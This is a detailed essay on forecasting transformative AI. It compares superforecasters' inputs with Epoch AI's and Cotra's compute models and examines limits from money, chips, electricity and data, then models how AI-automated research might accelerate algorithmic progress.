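Participants forecast how much the largest AI experiment would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050, but Hadshar calculated yearly growth from only the 2024 and 2050 figures. A participant who expected costs to rise quickly until 2030 and then level off would therefore look the same in the model as one who expected slow growth throughout.

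The question about algorithms was narrower still, covering only the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, better methods had reduced that compute 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Some teams extended this trend. Others expected little further progress because nobody had submitted new results to the public page that tracked it. The lack of submissions was a good reason to expect slow progress on that record, but weak evidence about AI in general. Even a team that expected the old trend to continue would have given a rate of about 1.7-fold a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

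### Where the superforecasters disagreed with the model

The inputs explain only a small part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, and the median expert put it at 16%. The model had produced 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs.

These gaps are easier to compare as odds. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' reduces the odds of transformative AI by 2070 from about 3.2:1 to about 1.1:1, a factor of 2.8. The superforecasters' direct answer gives odds that are lower by another factor of 29. For the experts, the corresponding factors are 1.7 and about 10.

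Most of the disagreement was therefore about parts of the forecast that the tournament's input questions did not cover. The superforecasters may have thought that transformative AI needs far more compute than Epoch AI assumed, or that no amount of compute would be enough with present methods. They may also have doubted that a capable system would transform the economy quickly.

Another answer from the survey helps to separate these possibilities. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. It counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. The model calculates when developers could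 train a capable enough system, which is an earlier stage.

On these figures, the factor of 29 is the product of a factor of about 7.5 between the model's output and AGI and a factor of about 3.8 between AGI and economic growth above 15%. So the superforecasters mainly doubted that such AI would exist by 2070, but they also doubted that it would have such a large economic effect.

A forecaster can have such doubts without disputing any growth rate. Suppose someone thinks the model gives the right probability if its basic approach is sound, and that the chance by 2070 is negligible if it isn't. An answer of 3.75% then implies that they see only a 7% chance that the approach is sound, and the experts' 16% implies about 25%. No improvement in the estimates for chips or budgets would bring this person close to Epoch AI's forecast.

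The direct answers are not very reliable either. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of economic growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% for the same event by 2100, and experts in the same survey gave 16% and 10%. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These inconsistencies are too small to explain the gap between 3.75% and 53%, but they are a reason to treat the factors as approximate.

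### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar did the same exercise with Cotra's biological anchors model, which bases its compute requirement on comparisons with nature. Cotra's own inputs gave about a 46% chance that developers could obtain the necessary compute by 2050, and a median date for transformative AI of 2050. The superforecasters' median inputs lowered the chance to about 20% and moved the median date to about 2090.

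| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

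Growth in spending made the most difference, though the fall in the price of compute also mattered a lot. If each column is extended to 2040 at constant rates, the most expensive run costs $64 billion on Cotra's figures and about $130 million on the superforecasters'. Multiplying by operations per dollar gives about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP for Cotra and 1.4 × 10^27 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' total is less than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

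These spending forecasts were reached in different ways. Cotra started from what a company might pay for a system that could transform the economy. She considered how much cash large technology companies held and could borrow, and what governments had spent on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She concluded that a company might spend $100 billion on compute for a final training run by 2040.

Many tournament participants instead started from current costs, which some thought had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and applied a modest multiplier. They argued that technology companies were cutting budgets and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Some suspected that researchers' recent spending had been partly to show off.

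Cotra's spending forecast has proved more accurate than the superforecasters'. If the largest run cost $61 million in 2023 and costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest run would cost about $210 million in 2024 and $750 million in 2025. By these estimates, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was a sixth of the cost, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was about a third too high. The superforecasters' median forecasts also imply a cost of about $300 million in 2050, which Epoch AI's trend would have passed by early 2025.

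Some of the gap in hardware price forecasts arises because the forecasters were answering different questions. The tournament asked about the retail price of a widely used processor. Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at two- to threefold, and for improvements specific to machine learning. But Cotra and the tournament's forecasters did disagree about the more distant future, where she gave more weight to the possibility that new technologies, such as computing with light, would make compute much cheaper.

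The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this did little to bring their dates forward. Hadshar lengthened their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years because the image-recognition question was narrow, and the results hardly changed. One likely reason is that Cotra's model limits the benefit of faster progress, because she assumed that the anchors with low compute requirements had less room left for savings.

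The result also varies with the uncertainty in the inputs. The superforecasters' most pessimistic inputs give a 7% chance by 2050, and their most optimistic give 32%, which is still below Cotra's 46%. The experts' range was wider, and their most optimistic inputs give 51%.

All these results use Cotra's compute requirement, because the tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI would need. If the requirement were low enough, even the slow growth the superforecasters predicted would be consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

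With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070 and Epoch AI's gives 53%. The superforecasters' direct answer again differed, at 3.75%. The 18-point gap between the models comes only partly from their different compute requirements, because only the exercise with Cotra's model also used the tournament's hardware prices. Even so, the gap shows that two forecasters could agree on inputs and still disagree on a probability.

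### Testing the biological anchors forecast against events

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most premises of Cotra's forecast held up well, but that its median date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which he summarizes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by including the research that AI systems do before they reach AGI. (A median of 2053 is consistent with Cotra's 46% chance by 2050.) Alexander considers even 2043 rather late. He thinks AI's contribution to its own development has barely begun to have an effect, so he looks for the error in the growth rates.

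Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The measured rate was 10.7-fold. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold.

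Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and operations per dollar, though they didn't account for training runs getting longer. They were much further off on algorithms, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%. Measured in factors of ten, that difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts of effective compute.

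The arithmetic of P and Q gives a rough idea of how far the date moves. At constant rates, growth of 10.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold shortens any wait by a factor of 1.85. A 33-year wait from 2020 becomes 18 years, which moves the date from 2053 to 2038. The same calculation moves Davidson's date from 2043 to 2032.

Davidson's model gave a date of about 2040 with its original settings, and Crox's changes brought this forward to 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, because Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander reports the 2030 date as the model's result with Epoch AI's numbers and attributes it to faster growth, which explains only about half of the change.

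Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet record, which showed a gain of about 68% a year and which the tournament later asked about. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test but not on a task that no system can yet do.

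That adjustment caused only part of the error. Using 68% a year unchanged would have closed about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, again measured in factors of ten. Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings there, while many remained to be found at the frontier. He cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

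This comparison tests the forecast's inputs rather than its date, which is still decades away. Alexander bases his judgement that the 2050s are no longer plausible on present trends and other people's forecasts. Someone who thinks present methods will stall well short of AGI could accept all his corrections to the growth rates and still expect AGI in the 2050s.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, Cotra's error was even larger than Alexander thinks. If Whitfill's rough correction to Ho and colleagues' estimate is right, efficiency improved by only about 13% a year between 2014 and 2023, and Cotra's 30% was too high. In that case, AI systems reached their present abilities with much less effective compute than Epoch AI's figures imply, which would suggest that Cotra overestimated the compute required rather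 than underestimating the growth rate.

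## Allowing for limits on chips, power, money and data

Extending present growth rates for ten years gives impossible numbers. If the largest training run cost $750 million in 2025 and costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run in 2035 would cost about $200 trillion, roughly twice the world's annual economic output. Growth in compute therefore has to slow. Forecasters can mostly ignore this for a milestone two years away, but for one eight years away they have to estimate when the slowdown will come and how much other progress will slow with it.

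The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024. It estimates how large a training run would be technically feasible by 2030 and mostly leaves aside whether anyone would pay for it:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
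| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because some steps in training have to follow one another, however many chips a developer has. Epoch AI thought a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so fivefold growth a year from mid-2025 would reach it in early 2029. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still finds it feasible for the main trends to continue until 2030. It lists the most credible reasons for a break in those trends: a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

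### Money

Most of the money for AI chips and data centres comes from a few large technology companies. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while their cash from operations grew 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. From then on, the companies could raise spending only by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

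The results for that quarter fit the forecast. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, so the four companies together were $26.6 billion short. Alphabet's spending exceeded what its operations brought in about two quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend for it implied, and Meta's did so about a year earlier. Investors reacted badly, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

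But the companies have not cut back. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the same four companies' capital spending for the quarter at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Analysts have also tended to underestimate this spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

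Oracle is one of the few companies that say when their capital spending will stop rising. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that Oracle expects this spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it wants to pay for growth without outside money. Alphabet expects a clear increase in 2027.

Borrowing could relax the limit on money for some time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of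 that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but the sums involved are large. Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of projects backed by supplier guarantees by 2028. At the price of the first deal, which covered just over 1 GW, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion. The guarantees also expose suppliers to their customers' problems, so a fall in demand for AI would weaken both borrower and guarantor. The Information reports the opposite view to Epoch's, that capital is already the main bottleneck, but its panel came from cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which have far less cash of their own than Google or Amazon.

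### Chips and memory

The leading AI companies can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% in mid-2026 and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 40% by the end of 2028 and over 80% by 2031. If other developers also expand, this faster growth will have to end sooner.

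After that, the leading companies' compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI expects this spending to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Two more doublings would bring it to nearly 4% of output by 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even if spending stayed constant, compute would still grow, because new and better chips would be added every year.

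Manufacturing may also fall short of what buyers can afford. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks: the equipment that joins chips and memory into one unit, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unsigned summary of one analyst's views, predicts that there will be a severe memory shortage and that memory and processor chips will be the main limits by 2030. There are already signs of supply problems. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, and Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies delivered computing capacity late.

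Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates the time from planning a project to using it:

| What the developer has to arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
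| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion of compute at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They will probably pay for a smaller one, wait for the returns and then decide about the next. If each tenfold expansion adds a year to the lead time, growth slows even when every stage succeeds. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI projected its growth. Epoch AI calculated that it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if that rate continued, but only around 2035 if lead times grew longer.

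The predicted slowdown has not shown up in OpenAI's budget, which roughly tripled in 2026. Companies can also shorten some lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Lead times for advanced chip factories are harder to shorten. For a new factory to produce chips in 2031, a company would have to decide to build it by about 2027.

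Better chip designs can increase the supply of computing power before new factories open. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were faster.

Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth will end sooner. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and projects that it will reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the speed of the largest training systems has grown 3.55-fold a year since 2022, counting a site planned for 2026. Multiplying the two rates gives almost exactly the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Once runs stop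 getting longer, compute will grow only about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster, so a thousandfold increase would take 5.5 years instead of 4.3.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on a cluster that needed 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. A single company might have 8 GW available across several sites by 2030, within a range of 2 to 45 GW.

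Later estimates are similar. A joint study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would probably draw 4–16 GW. At the time of the study, AI data centres in the United States had a total capacity of about 5 GW. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, and considered power a more likely obstacle than chips or capital, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

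Data from 2026 make an early power limit look less likely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1 GW to 5 GW in just under two years, whereas the 2024 study projected campuses of 1–5 GW only by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* argues that the United States can add 20 GW a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid improvements.

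Developers can also get around a local power shortage by spreading a training run across several sites or by building their own gas or solar plants, which takes three to five years. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, if it orders early enough. In a forecast, electricity is better treated as a source of delay and extra cost than as a fixed limit.

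### Data

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, and Epoch AI expected that to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the data limit in mid-2028 and the high end in 2033. The range is wide because much of the text on the web is poor and nobody knows how many times a model can usefully train on the same text.

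Some researchers worry more about skills that people have never written down. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, makes this case in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. AI researchers design experiments, judge which ideas are promising and run huge computing clusters, and much of what they know comes from experience. Reed argues that a model that learns more from each example would still lack examples of these skills. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks collecting enough data would take months, and learning how to use it would take longer. He expects such delays to add several years to a rapid takeoff in AI progress.

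Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is already a bottleneck. To train models to resist attacks, his company needs specialists who can attack AI systems, and few top ones are available to hire. If developers try to scale up too quickly, he warned, "you'll just produce slop". Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous amounts of recorded expert work in every field they are meant to master.

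Tom Davidson of Forethought disagrees. Developers can already produce checked synthetic data for mathematics and programming. They also pay for outside data, and some guess that they use about 20% of their compute to generate more. Davidson expects spending on that scale to solve the problem. He also points out that people learn from far less data than current models do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. If AI researchers find a learning method that efficient, a model that has mastered many kinds of digital work might need only a small amount of human data to learn the rest.

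The driving example is weaker than it looks, because a teenager starts with some sixteen years' experience of the physical world. But it shows that 20 hours of task-specific data can be enough for a learner with the right background. The disagreement is about whether models can get that background from simulations and checkable problems. METR found that progress was exponential on checkable tasks but that AI-designed evaluations were still useless, which suggests that skills don't yet transfer easily.

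I found no estimate of when a shortage of expert data will start to limit progress, and it may already do so in some fields. For a milestone that requires research judgement or physical work, Reed's argument supports assuming slower software progress from the start. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a similar reason for long forecasts. It puts the full automation of remote work about a decade away on current trends, but predicts that those trends will slow, giving much weight to shortages of real-world data and of compute for experiments.

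### How a compute slowdown could spread to algorithms

If limits on money or chips slow the growth of compute, algorithmic progress may slow too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the consequences in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start by assuming that an AI model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the law of research used in *GATE*, except that compute for experiments is the only research input.

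Under that law, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of the time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of more training compute, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. All growth rates are continuous.

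Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, which by the formula means that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles every seven and a half months, close to METR's original figure of seven. If the growth rate of compute halves, to about 1.9-fold a year, the horizon takes 15 months to double.

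To test whether ε is constant, they compared models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated others from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within groups. This rose to 95% after they corrected for Meta training its small and large models on the same amount of text.

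The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and additional compute appears to help less in the largest models. It also tests only the link from training compute to time horizon, not the more controversial assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast is that a model with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies, and that a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If additional compute also helps less and less, even a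 one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

Critics reject the assumption that experiment compute is the only research input that matters. If researchers' work also matters, AI systems that do this work could speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules this out. When they add human researchers to it, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. But that version leaves out AI systems that do research, whose number could grow much faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the case for a compute bottleneck unconvincing.

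### P and Q when compute slows

The invented forecasters P and Q show what this dispute does to a date. Of the 15 index points a year that both expect at present, P credits 10 to compute and Q credits 5, with the rest coming from software. Suppose the milestone is 120 points away and growth changes after year 4, when both forecasts have covered 60 points:

| Compute growth after year 4 | Software progress after year 4 | P's forecast | Q's forecast |
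|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 8 years | 8 years |
| Halves | As now | 4 + 60 ÷ (5 + 5) = 10 years | 4 + 60 ÷ (2.5 + 10) = 8.8 years |
| Stops | As now | 4 + 60 ÷ 5 = 16 years | 4 + 60 ÷ 10 = 10 years |
| Halves | Halves | 4 + 60 ÷ (5 + 2.5) = 12 years | 4 + 60 ÷ (2.5 + 5) = 12 years |

The weights matter when only compute slows. P loses 5 points a year and Q loses 2.5 if compute growth halves, and they lose 10 and 5 if it stops. If software growth halves along with compute growth, both lose 7.5 of their 15 points, so the weights don't matter. The last row is roughly what Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. Someone who accepts that model doesn't need to settle how much each input contributed in the past, but does need a good estimate of when compute will slow.

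In reality, software progress would probably take time to adjust to slower growth in research effort. P would then reach the milestone in 10 to 12 years, and Q in 8.8 to 12. If the milestone were only 60 points away, both would reach it in year 4 and the slowdown would not affect either date.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

P and Q also assume that 15 points a year is the normal pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that recent progress has been unusually fast. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and the pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled at about the same time. The essay attributes the speedup to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a very small share of training compute, which they can do only once. It therefore predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026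 or 2027.

If progress slowed, models would keep the ability they had already gained. Time horizons that double every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven months, end up about ten times longer. But a forecaster who assumed the faster pace would continue would expect later milestones too early. If the index rises 15 points a year for two more years and then 7.5 points a year, a milestone 60 points away takes six years instead of four, and one 120 points away takes 14 instead of eight.

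The speedup also fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' rule, because horizon growth roughly doubled while compute growth did not rise to match. The rule could still describe the long-run trend if reinforcement learning was a one-time catch-up. But if developers keep finding improvements that need little extra compute, a compute slowdown will slow progress less than the rule predicts.

By autumn 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in the ECI or in the latest doubling time reported for METR's horizons. Horizons measured at 80% reliability give the essay's view some support. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that these seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower trend after OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI's internal success rates later in 2026 also imply much slower growth at 80% reliability than at 50%. A forecaster whose milestone requires reliable work therefore has more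 reason to plan for the slower pace.

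## Allowing for AI that does AI research

So far, P and Q have assumed that people do the research behind software progress. If AI systems take over part of that work, better AI adds research effort, which produces better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Forecasters who accept that this feedback loop exists still disagree about whether it would keep speeding up progress or soon fade.

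The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. They ask instead whether there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without additional human researchers or chips. They avoid the more common term "recursive self-improvement" because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback and others only for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans.

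### When the loop sustains itself

The law of research gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as

g = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, λ sets how much additional effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with k × A, where k is a constant, gives

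g = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement raises the growth rate. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. Real systems would first reach some physical limit, which the formula doesn't include.

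If λ/β is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If λ/β is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the same set-up to simulate progress after AI has automated AI research. It holds compute for experiments constant and makes cognitive labour proportional to the level of software.

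### Estimates of the returns to research

Published estimates of the ratio lie on both sides of 1. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI collects several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give two others in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
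| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in it. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models came largely from work on computer vision. To measure output, they had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that it was constant.

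Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. They guess that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, and weight compute and staff accordingly. This gives returns of about 0.96.

Tadepalli's estimate has a different weakness, which is that it relies on widely differing estimates of efficiency growth. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs models, not how efficiently it trains them, so he starts from falling prices for running models. Because those data cover few models and a short period, he combines them with three estimates based on training. The four imply yearly efficiency gains from 9% to more than threefold. Using only the lowest would give returns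 of about 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4. The lowest counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, so the dispute about scale-dependent progress affects his result too.

Better data would not fix every problem with the law of research. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but a sudden supply of AI researchers could multiply that effort by thousands. The law also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

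The number of researchers also doesn't measure how capable they are. A million copies of GPT-2 would contribute almost nothing to AI research. If each new generation of AI finds ideas that no number of older systems could find, the feedback loop may be stronger than the estimates imply. But it would be weaker if the intelligence that matters for research has grown more slowly than efficiency, which may be the case.

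### Replacing compute with labour

The main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra AI researchers may end up waiting for experiments to finish. Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

F = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, L is research labour by people and AI, and C is the compute available for experiments, each set to 1 today. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and C stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes F = √(L × C), and F has no ceiling.

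| ρ | F with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

If research effort hits a ceiling, progress eventually stops accelerating, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort no longer grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that under such a ceiling, progress could speed up indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find over time. They consider this implausible, because in that case human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

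Even without a ceiling, a shortage of compute raises the threshold for λ/β. If ρ is zero and both inputs have equal weight, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%, so λ/β has to be above 2 instead of 1. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, it has to be above 3, which is higher than any central estimate in the table of returns.

### Which value of ρ fits the evidence

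Researchers at Epoch AI illustrated the compute objection with a study of American manufacturing, which found a substitution parameter, ρ, of about −0.4 between labour and physical capital. If that also held for AI research, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about six times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Most of these values imply a maximum speed-up of less than 32 times.

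Davidson thinks AI research depends less on compute than these estimates suggest. The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, but AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects within a year or so. With more time, a factory with twice as many workers can reorganise to make better use of them, and studies of longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

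The economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a gain of that size from talent alone would exceed the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4.

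He also lists ways abundant labour could save compute, such as designing better experiments, stopping failed ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. He therefore thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about what good researchers could do, and someone who thinks experiments already waste little compute would set the ceiling lower.

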